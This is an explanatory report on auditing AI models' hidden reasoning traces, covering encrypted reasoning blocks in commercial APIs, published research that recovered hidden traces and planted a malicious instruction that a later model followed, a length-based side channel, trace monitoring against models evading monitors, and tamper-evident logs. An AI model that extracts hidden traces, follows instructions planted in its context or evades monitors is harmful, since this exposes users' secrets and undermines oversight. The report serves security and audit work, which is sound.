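# Auditing hidden AI reasoning without exposing its contents

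## Why reasoning is hidden and what an auditor could check without reading it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model generates while it works on a task, before or between its visible answers and actions. A model solving a hard mathematics problem may write several thousand words of attempts, checks and corrections before giving a two-line answer. The company that runs the model, called the provider, holds this text and usually either hides it from the user entirely or shows only a summary.

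Hidden reasoning traces create a difficulty for auditors. An auditor here is anyone outside the provider who has to check a claim about the traces, such as an evaluator, a regulator, a court or a customer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists trace monitoring, along with safety training and behavioural testing, as one of the company's layers of defence against misbehaving models. A provider that reports finding no problems in a month of traces is therefore making a safety claim, and outsiders who cannot see the traces have to take it on trust. Cryptographers and privacy researchers have built tools for related problems, such as counting votes without learning who voted for whom. Some of those tools also work for reasoning traces, though they differ considerably in the resources they need and in what they leave unchecked.

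### Why providers withhold traces

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning traces from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces. Willison quoted this explanation in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* and inferred two main motives from it, safety and protection against rivals.

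OpenAI had a commercial motive for hiding o1's reasoning traces and a less obvious safety motive. Traces are most useful for monitoring when the model writes freely, so OpenAI chose not to train o1 to follow its content policies in them. The traces may therefore contain things the company would never want in an answer, and it did not want to show them to users. Hiding the traces is thus partly a way to keep them useful for the company's own monitoring.

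Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, surveyed practice in March 2025 and found that the Chinese company DeepSeek still returned full traces to developers, while OpenAI returned none but charged for them at the price of visible output. By July 2026, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning readable traces. They instead send an encrypted copy, sometimes with a summary, and outsiders have at times managed to decode the encrypted copy.

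Providers today justify hiding reasoning mainly by the risk of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) concerns distillation without permission. A student may acquire the teacher's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, without the safeguards OpenAI put around the teacher. Reasoning traces make especially good training material because they contain steps that the final answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives much the same reason in its *Issue Brief* (2026) for calling traces a prime target.

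There is evidence that a model can learn a lot from a small number of traces. Chen and colleagues cite an open 32-billion-parameter model that learned from 1,000 questions with curated traces and, using a method that forces longer reasoning, beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. There is also evidence of demand for traces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though that figure covers all kinds of distillation.

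How much hiding the reasoning helps is less clear. In an internal OpenAI study, two copies of one student model learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive security. One copy saw the exact traces, and the other saw what a user sees, including the summaries. After the first round of training, the exact-trace student generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works as a model practises tasks. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-trace student then led only at the largest computing budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller budgets. The agency report in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favourably, saying that the advantage persisted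 at higher budgets. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. These results support that conclusion mainly for copiers with a lot of computing power.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks using data that current services return improved student models' reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces, provided that reinforcement learning followed. They infer that any defence probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct an approximate trace. Summaries may leak that much. In one experiment they cite, researchers rebuilt rough traces from the answers and summaries of a small OpenAI model, then trained another model on them. That model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, against 68.4% after training on answers alone.

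Protecting users' data is a separate reason for providers to hide reasoning, and the evidence for it is more direct. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions. They asked the models whether to share a given field with, for example, a restaurant taking a booking, and told them to write placeholders instead of real values while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models followed this instruction in about 1% of traces or fewer. Private values appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and forcing three of the models to reason six times as long raised the share by 12 percentage points. The values appear because a model deciding whether to share the user's age, for instance, writes the age down. When the researchers anonymised the reasoning afterwards, the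 models performed worse on their tasks.

Panfilov and colleagues found far lower rates in 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted publicly. At least one private item appeared in 0.3% of the 315,320 traces and in 4.9% of the sessions. The rates are probably lower because Green and colleagues built every prompt around private data. But 64 of the 704 private items from genuine user sessions appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and some may have remained because the user had cleaned up only the visible text. Requests to remove secrets from a session were a recurring trigger, because the model first listed the secrets in its reasoning.

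Traces can also contain hazardous detail that the answer omits. Panfilov and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about easily stolen cars. The visible answer was harmless advice to manufacturers, but the trace discussed the vulnerable makes and their weak points. We can't tell from one demonstration how often this happens, but it is a natural result of how developers train these models. They train a model to keep harmful detail out of its answers but often don't train the trace in the same way, because a model that learns to write presentable reasoning may become harder to monitor.

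### The case for wider access

Willison, who builds software on language models, objected to the policy from the start on grounds of transparency. O’Shei (2026) responded directly to the November statement in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what their automated systems are doing. He grants that traces are not always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that a process is going wrong, so a customer without them may find out only after the agent has done something destructive.

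Chen and colleagues add that open traces let engineers find the step where a system went wrong and let outsiders spot problems such as a hiring tool applying a biased criterion. They also see distillation as a benefit because it produces small models that run on ordinary devices. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further in a post, calling distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works".

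These arguments support different degrees of disclosure. If Zuckerberg is right, the main commercial reason for secrecy no longer holds, but the traces still contain passwords and hazardous details. O'Shei's argument supports showing customers the traces of their own agents, but it has little bearing on whether a regulator or a researcher should see everyone's. Chen and colleagues also concede that raw traces can mislead lay readers, who may trust a flawed argument because it is long and detailed.

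Their compromise is tiered access. Academic researchers would get full traces after ethics review, with personal data removed and a binding promise not to redistribute them. Businesses would buy restricted access under licence, with outside audits and fines of up to 200% of the licence fee, and the general public would see a short, readable version. The scheme widens access, but researchers in the top tier would still receive the text itself. An auditor could learn several of the things they might want to know without anyone handing it over.

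### What an auditor can ask

The possible questions are ordered from weak to strong. Good answers to later questions are generally more informative and harder to obtain.

1. *Existence.* Did the model generate a trace for this task, and does the provider still hold it? A bill that lists reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text) is already some evidence.
2. *Integrity.* Is the trace that the provider holds today identical to the one it recorded at the time? A yes rules out later editing. It does not rule out editing before the record was made.
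3. *Completeness.* Did the provider record every trace that it should have recorded? A missing trace leaves nothing to inspect, so the auditor needs some independent count to compare with, such as the number of requests the model served.
4. *Origin.* Did this model, given this prompt, generate this trace and then this answer? A provider could otherwise attach a tidy trace that another model wrote afterwards.
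5. *Property.* Does the trace contain a given thing, for example a customer's name or a plan to delete files? Somebody has to turn the property into a test that a machine or a person can apply, and that test will have errors.
6. *Frequency.* How often does the property occur across all traces in some period, or across all traces of one model?
7. *Faithfulness.* Does the trace reflect what actually caused the model's behaviour? A genuine, complete and unaltered trace may still give a wrong account of how the model reached its answer.

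Answering one question does not necessarily answer the ones before it. A provider can show that one trace lacks a certain phrase without showing anything about the traces it left out. But a figure for how often something appears in the traces is of little use unless the set is complete, because omitting traces that contain it lowers the figure. Unlike the other six questions, which concern records and the programs that produced them, faithfulness concerns how the model works, so no seal or proof attached to the text can settle it.

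### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements in which a party learns the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. A system provides it by enforcing rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents.

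Such arrangements face three problems, all of which apply to reasoning traces. Trask and colleagues call the most basic one the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives a copy of some data can do what they like with it. The academic tier proposed by Chen and colleagues has this weakness, because only a contract restrains the reader. The second is the bundling problem, which arises because revealing one fact often means revealing others, as when a driver has to show a name and address to prove their age. A trace that shows a model planning to deceive its user may also contain that user's source code. Appointing a trusted inspector avoids both problems but creates a third, the recursive oversight problem, because someone then has to oversee the inspector.

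Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. Suppose a regulator asks a provider whether any trace from last month mentions evading a monitor (a program or person that watches the model for misbehaviour). The regulator supplies a classifier, a program that labels a text yes or no, and the provider has the traces.

*Input privacy* means that a party can process information without seeing it. The classifier has to run over the traces without letting the regulator, or any contractor who operates the machines, read them. The regulator may also need to keep the classifier secret from the provider, because a provider that could study it beforehand might look for wordings that evade it.

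An answer can itself reveal private information, and *output privacy* limits what a recipient can infer from it. A single yes or no about a whole month reveals almost nothing about any one customer, but a regulator who could keep asking narrower questions, first about one customer on one afternoon and then about one phrase, would eventually reconstruct the text. The parties can cap the number of questions. They can also add enough random noise to published counts to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result.

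Next, the regulator needs to know that the test used the right data, which is called *input verification*. The provider has to show that the tested traces are last month's, that they come from the models in question, and that it neither altered nor omitted any. A dishonest provider would be tempted to cheat at this step, because it can pass a properly run test by withholding the traces that show wrongdoing.

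*Output verification* is meant to give the regulator evidence that the agreed classifier ran on those traces and that the reported answer is the one it returned. Without that evidence, the provider could substitute a cruder classifier or report "no" without running one. In ordinary audits, the inspector gets this assurance by examining the data, as a tax auditor examines the accounts. Trask and colleagues hope for an auditor who learns only the results of targeted tests and can still confirm that the tests ran correctly.

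Trask and colleagues use the term *flow governance* for the question of who can change the rules. Somebody might want to swap the classifier, extend the search to another month, or open the offending trace if the answer is yes. Trask and colleagues compare shared control over such changes to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. The regulator and the provider might each hold a key, and perhaps a court another, so that nobody could act alone.

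The answer can mislead even when all five parts are in place. Suppose the provider recorded ten million traces last month and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless trace in ten thousand. It will flag about a thousand harmless traces, so the answer to whether any trace was flagged will be yes regardless of what the model did. Some traces will also mention evading a monitor only because the user was writing a paper about monitors. The regulator needs a more precise question and a classifier with known error rates, which cryptography can't provide.

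Trask and colleagues wrote four years before o1, and their examples are medical and other open research, electricity meters and credit scoring. They acknowledged that the field lacked general-purpose software for computing on hidden data and that some of the methods were very slow. They also warned that the tools work the same way whatever the purpose of the people who set them up. An audit can keep every trace completely hidden and still check something useless, particularly if the provider chose what to check.

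### Six cryptographic terms

Proposals for auditing hidden reasoning combine a small number of cryptographic building blocks.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, typically 256 bits long whatever the length of the input. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Finding two different texts with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the text has not changed.

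A *commitment* lets a provider fix a piece of data now without revealing it. The provider can hash the reasoning trace together with a long random string and publish the result. If it later discloses the trace and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. The random string stops outsiders from guessing a predictable trace and hashing the guess to confirm it.

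*Encryption* scrambles readable text so that only someone with the right key can recover it. It keeps a trace confidential in storage or in transit, but by itself it gives an auditor no assurance about what the scrambled text contains.

To make a *digital signature*, the signer combines the data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but a provider can still sign a false record.

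A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. A provider might use one to prove that the trace behind a published commitment does not contain a certain phrase. The proof covers only the statement as written, so the trace could still contain a paraphrase.

*Remote attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which program is running inside a secure enclave, an isolated environment meant to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. The statement normally includes a hash of the program, which an auditor can compare with the hash of the test both sides agreed on. The auditor then relies on the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's isolation instead of the provider's word alone.

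## Encrypted reasoning blocks in commercial APIs

Software developers use commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. When a reasoning model answers through the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the customer's software can receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning trace along with the answer. The customer can't read this copy, but stores it and sends it back later so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The encrypted copies that customers already hold look like a good starting point for an audit of hidden reasoning.

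### How the blocks work

Suppose a company uses a model to repair software. The model reasons about a failing test and asks to see a file. The provider's server returns that request with the encrypted block. The company's computer reads the file, then sends back its contents, the conversation so far and the block. The server decrypts the block and adds the reasoning to the model's input, and the model continues from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Thinking* tells customers to return blocks complete and unmodified in exchanges like this one. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, returning earlier reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks.

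Panfilov and colleagues describe the block as an envelope made with authenticated encryption, a standard method that hides a text and also detects changes to it. The envelope has four parts:

- The *ciphertext* is the encrypted trace.
- The *nonce* is a number that the server uses only once, so that two identical traces give different ciphertexts.
- The *header* describes the block. Depending on the provider, it may name the model, the type of block, the format version and the key that the server used.
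- The *authentication tag* is a short code that the server computes from the ciphertext and other protected fields with its secret key. When the block comes back, the server repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means that someone has changed something.

Without the tag, a customer could write false reasoning and get the model to treat it as its own.

Outsiders have had to infer much of how these blocks work, because no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme by July 2026. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, worked out the general structure by examining blocks and altering them. Longer reasoning produced larger blocks, and any change to the encrypted parts caused an error. His diagram of OpenAI's format is partly a guess. Anthropic calls its field a signature, but he found no digital signature in it.

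Providers could store the traces, and OpenAI does so by default, giving the customer an identifier to include in later requests. But storage costs money, and some customers don't allow it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. When these customers send back an encrypted block, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it and discards it without writing anything to disk. Anthropic likewise says it uses its signature field to keep its APIs stateless, meaning that the server doesn't have to remember a conversation between requests.

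### What a sealed copy gives an auditor

The provider can't quietly edit or delete the customer's copy of the encrypted block, because the customer stores it. Under zero data retention, it may be the only copy left. The block's size is also some evidence that a reasoning trace exists.

Verifying the copy is much harder. Anyone can check a digital signature, but checking an authentication tag requires the secret key, so an auditor has to ask the provider. Even if the provider shared the key with the auditor, a valid tag would not prove that a block was the original, because anyone with the key can also create valid tags. In a dispute, the provider could produce a second valid block and claim it was the original. The customer would then need separate evidence to show which block it received, such as an independently dated record.

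In practice, a customer can test a block only by sending it back and seeing whether the API accepts it, and neither result is conclusive. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported a fault that made its service reject genuine blocks when customers moved conversations between the cloud platforms that offer its models. An accepted request doesn't show that the model used the block either, because Anthropic drops blocks that the receiving model can't read and processes the rest of the request.

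### How researchers recovered hidden traces

In May 2026 Matthew Green found that he could reuse unaltered blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic in other sessions and other accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other models. He concluded that each provider was probably encrypting everyone's reasoning with a single key. That would be a serious obstacle to an audit, since a provider couldn't hand over the key to one customer's traces without exposing all the others.

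He had little success reading the blocks. In one case a model repeated a social security number from a block created in a different account, but models mostly obeyed earlier instructions to keep a secret. He learned more from the length of the reasoning. He got a model to reason for longer when a secret bit was 1 than when it was 0, so he could infer the bit from the size of the block or the response time. He tested this on one eight-bit secret in 80 trials, ten for each bit. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this leak, and even publishing only the lengths of traces can reveal information.

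Matthew Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation.

Panfilov and colleagues showed in August that the consequences were more serious. The providers' servers would open a genuine block for anyone who presented it, in any session, and often for a different model from the one that had written it. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, whose blocks didn't work with any of the other Claude models tested. Some models are less well protected than others against disclosing their reasoning, so a block's contents were only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. The researchers recovered traces from all three providers without breaking the encryption or obtaining a key.

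To test the quality of the recovered text, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. They compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. They report that the median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers and that 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length.

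These figures don't prove that the recovered wording was correct. The researchers had no original traces to compare with, and a paraphrase of the same length would have scored just as well. They also had to assume that the billed counts were exact. The private data they recovered is better evidence, because most of the items from genuine user sessions also appeared in the visible conversation. The basic method gave the recovering model only the block, and a model inventing text would be very unlikely to produce a user's real password.

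In the 315,320 blocks from publicly posted agent sessions, Panfilov and colleagues count 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions. They advise users to remove the blocks before sharing a session, because users can't clean the encrypted part, and to treat any secrets in sessions already shared as exposed.

The researchers also planted a malicious instruction inside a block, and a model in a later, unrelated session followed it as though it were its own earlier reasoning. The block passed the provider's own test, which matters for an audit because a valid tag showed that the provider's server had sealed the text, but not that the reasoning belonged to the conversation where it appeared.

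### What the providers changed

In May, Matthew Green advised the companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. The main fix adopted after the August study does roughly this by including session information in the envelope, so a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. Panfilov and colleagues say that all three providers acknowledged the report and that the attacks it described no longer work.

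Anthropic has published the most detail. It now checks that the standing instructions, the list of tools and every message before a block have not changed since the model wrote it. Each block also records the one before it. A customer can remove blocks from the start of a conversation, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. By December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check covered every account on two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four others it covered only accounts created since 31 August. Four models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, would read a block only for the account that created it or a linked account. The company says the restrictions are meant to hinder distillation and to protect private data in shared or leaked sessions.

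After these changes, customer software that shortens or rewrites earlier parts of a conversation gets an error on the affected accounts unless the developer lets the API discard the reasoning. Discarding it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model generates.

The changes are useful to auditors, though Anthropic didn't design them for audits. The check ties a trace to the conversation that preceded it, which helps establish the trace's origin, and it can reveal a block missing from the middle. But Anthropic still performs the check. If an outside auditor submitted a customer's block from an unlinked account, the newest models would ignore it.

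OpenAI said at the end of September that in July, before the study appeared, it had found a coordinated attempt to extract reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attempt included 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, and OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded. The company has since strengthened protections across users, organisations and families of models, but still had to extend them to partner-hosted versions of its models. The same article describes a September report in which Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of saving Claude's encrypted blocks and recovering the traces in new sessions.

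The security firm Xint found that OpenAI's August fixes didn't cover compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into another encrypted item, and that hidden reasoning could still leak through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI closed this gap on 23 October. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reports that Google declined to comment on the original study, as did OpenAI at the time. In the same article, Panfilov says that some traces remain extractable and that removing the risk entirely would require redesigning the APIs. The risk is hard to remove because a model has to receive its earlier reasoning in readable form to continue from it.

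Encryption therefore protects a trace only as well as the rules on who may have it decrypted. In both the August and October findings, the provider's own service decrypted the trace for someone who shouldn't have had it, without anyone breaking the cipher. An audit would add another authorised reader, so its designers would have to specify which traces the auditor may have decrypted and for what purpose, and ensure that every program able to decrypt a trace follows those rules. Splitting the key among several parties prevents any one of them from decrypting a trace alone, but the parties still have to decide which requests to approve.

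### Summaries as partial disclosure

Providers also disclose some reasoning as readable summaries. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summaries, and the reasoning model never receives them. Many of Anthropic's newer models return no summary unless the customer requests one. In October 2025, the company still invited customers who needed full traces from its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team, and said such cases were rare. No display setting on its current API returns the raw text.

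Summaries leave out most of the reasoning trace. Panfilov and colleagues recovered about five times as much text as the summaries contained. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports a similar ratio for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with an average of about 3,200 reasoning tokens summarized in about 690.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a reasoning trace a reader could reconstruct from the question, the answer and a summary. They used the full traces of an open model to train a second model to expand these three inputs into a detailed trace. They then applied it to DeepSeek's R1, another open model, to compare the reconstructions with the real traces. The reconstructions were 81% as long as the originals on average. They scored about 53 on a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100, while a model without this training that was simply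 prompted to expand the summary scored 35. Two texts that solve the same problem will inevitably share some words, so a score of 53 is far from recovering the original.

Even so, the reconstructions worked well as training material. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model on traces reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, and it scored 77.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 56.8% after training on the answers and summaries alone. On a set of harder science and mathematics questions, the score rose from 11.7% to 42.3%. Summaries probably protect specific private details better than they protect a model's skill, since a password that appears in neither the summary nor the answer can be recovered only by guessing.

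An auditor needs to know whether a summary is accurate and what it omits. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this against the trace. If the summarising model left out a sentence about deceiving the user, the summary could look just as complete, and the customer could find the omission in their encrypted copy only if the provider agreed to decrypt it.

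## Certificate Transparency: how an append-only log exposes tampering

A customer who holds an encrypted reasoning block needs an independently dated record to prove which block the provider sent. An append-only log can supply one. People can add entries to it, and outsiders can detect any change to an old entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to identify themselves.

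### Why website certificates needed a log

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and a browser trusts many of them. If one makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor may obtain a certificate for the bank's domain that browsers will accept, and the bank may never find out.

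Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed public logs as a way for the bank to find out. The system works as follows:

1. The authority submits a certificate to a log, often just before issuing it.
2. The log's server returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period (the maximum merge delay).
3. The website sends the timestamp to browsers along with the certificate, and they check the signature.
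4. Programs called monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that the owner of a domain didn't order.

The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but the owner can see it and ask the authority to revoke it.

Browsers make logging hard to avoid. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks the connection if a publicly trusted certificate arrives without evidence of logging. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* says Chrome checks nearly every website certificate this way, though company administrators can set exceptions. Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates, but Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a vendor's account, reports that Chrome set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for them to start logging every certificate they issue.

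### Hash chains

The logs build on an older idea. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out to give digital files the protection of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to insert or remove unnoticed. In their scheme, a client sends a time-stamping service only the hash of a document, so the service never sees the document. The service links each request to the previous one.

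The simplest append-only log of this kind is a hash chain. The operator hashes entry 1 to get a value c1, then hashes c1 together with entry 2 to get c2, and so on. If the operator later changes entry 3 in a chain of a thousand entries, every value from c3 to c1000 changes. Anyone who wrote down the original c1000 can see that the log was altered.

The chain protects against tampering only if somebody outside has kept one of its hashes. A computer can recalculate a thousand hashes almost instantly, and a newcomer would see nothing wrong with the altered chain. Haber and Stornetta's scheme also gives other clients copies of the links, so a sceptic can contact them one after another. They conceded that a dishonest service could still prepare a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

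Publishing a log's latest hash makes it much harder to rewrite the log unnoticed. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes the company Surety, which has used the scheme since 1995 and was still printing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018. To rewrite its log unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

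Hash chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to the chain ending in c1000, an auditor needs c2, entry 3 and all 997 later entries. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, if the log were a hash chain. Their tree-based log needed about 3 KB.

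### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, had already proposed trees for this purpose. They borrowed the structure from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who had used it for directories of public keys. Certificate logs use the same kind of tree. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                    root
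               /            \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator hashes each entry to get the bottom row, so h3 is the hash of entry 3. It then hashes neighbouring values in pairs. Hashing h3 with h4 gives h34, and hashing h12 with h34 gives h1234. Hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the root, the single value at the top. If anyone changes entry 3, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change.

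Certificate logs put one fixed byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without this difference, someone could present "h1 followed by h2" as a log entry, because its hash would be h12. A tree of eight certificates could then pass for a tree of four meaningless entries.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has entry 3 and the root. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the auditor does the following:

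1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 is in the tree. A different entry could produce the same root only if someone had found two inputs with the same hash. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other seven entries.

Proofs stay short because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A tree with 23 levels of pairing holds about 8.4 million entries and one with 24 holds about 16.8 million, so each proof in a log of 10 million needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

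### Tree heads and consistency proofs

The auditor in this example already had the root. In practice, the operator supplies it in a *signed tree head*, a signed statement of the time, the number of entries and the root. The signature stops the operator from later denying that it issued the tree head.

Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to open-source software for such logs, tells clients to keep their own copies of old tree heads. Otherwise a dishonest operator could change a record, rebuild the whole tree and sign the new root. Every inclusion proof from the rebuilt tree would be valid.

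A *consistency proof* lets someone with an old tree head check that a newer tree still contains everything the old one did. Suppose the auditor saved a head when the log had six entries. At that point the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor makes two calculations:

- Hashing h1234 with h56 must give the old root.
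- Hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678, and hashing h1234 with h5678 must give the new root.

Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, which together fix the first six entries. If the operator had changed entry 3 in the meantime, no set of hashes could produce both roots. For a log of 10 million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

Running the log also takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

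Crosby and Wallach also showed how an operator can use a tree to prove that a list of search results is complete. A client marks certain events as important when it adds them. Each point in the tree records whether any event below it is marked, and the hashes cover this information. When an auditor asks for all the marked events, the operator can skip branches that contain none and prove that it hasn't left any out. The method depends on clients marking events correctly. The same technique lets an operator delete old records under an agreed policy and prove that it kept everything the policy protects.

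### Split views

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two trees. It shows the people it wants to deceive a tree containing a false certificate for the bank's domain, and shows the bank's monitor a tree without that certificate. Each group receives signed tree heads, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs that are consistent with one another. This is called a *split view*, and nobody who sees only one of the trees can detect it.

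Comparing tree heads exposes the attack. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator misbehaved. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, anyone can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them, which it won't be able to produce.

Someone still has to compare the tree heads. Laurie, Langley and Kasper expected browsers and monitors to exchange them with one another, a practice known as gossip, but left the method to a separate document. The successor to their specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), still doesn't define a method. It describes gossip as an area of active research and concedes that, until something better exists, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, even though the system was designed to make such trust unnecessary.

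Gossip also raises a privacy problem. A browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log reveals which website its user is visiting. An auditor who requests a proof about one record likewise reveals an interest in that record. Laurie, Langley and Kasper suggest requesting proofs in batches, or getting them from a trusted auditor with a full copy of the log.

Independent witnesses can compare tree heads for everyone. A witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof from the old head and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Users reject any tree head that lacks enough witness signatures.

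The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses an operator would have to corrupt. Suppose a log has five witnesses and users require three signatures. Two conflicting trees would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If users require four signatures, the two trees need eight, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. Requiring four makes collusion harder, but the log stops working for its users if two witnesses are offline.

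In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a form of witnessing in which a document's hash selects a group of other clients at random, and each signs it with the time. A forger would have to keep altering the document until its hash happened to select only accomplices. If one client in ten is corrupt and the scheme requires 20 signatures, that takes about 10^20 attempts on average. In *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (2002), Maniatis and Baker had services that don't trust one another link their histories so that each could check the others.

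Certificate Transparency relies mainly on other safeguards. Websites can present timestamps from several logs, which makes it harder for one log and one authority to conspire. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, Google checks that each log is available, append-only and consistent before Chrome accepts it, and log operators must report organisational changes that affect their independence. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, describes the continuing checks on inclusion and consistency. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the incidents these checks find and aim to respond within 24 hours. Much of the checking therefore depends on Google, which also operates its own logs.

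### A log that failed

A monitor is supposed to download a log's entries, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the one the operator signed. In the summer of 2021, Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, noticed that the roots didn't match for Yeti 2022, a log operated by the certificate authority DigiCert. One bit was wrong in the stored hash of one certificate, out of tens of millions of entries. The likely cause was a hardware fault.

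DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it had already signed tree heads based on the wrong hash, and correcting the hash would have produced a tree that didn't match them. Finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash was also computationally infeasible. DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to the log, even though nobody had acted dishonestly. An accident and an attack fail the check in the same way, so people who depend on a log need a plan for what to do if it has to be retired.

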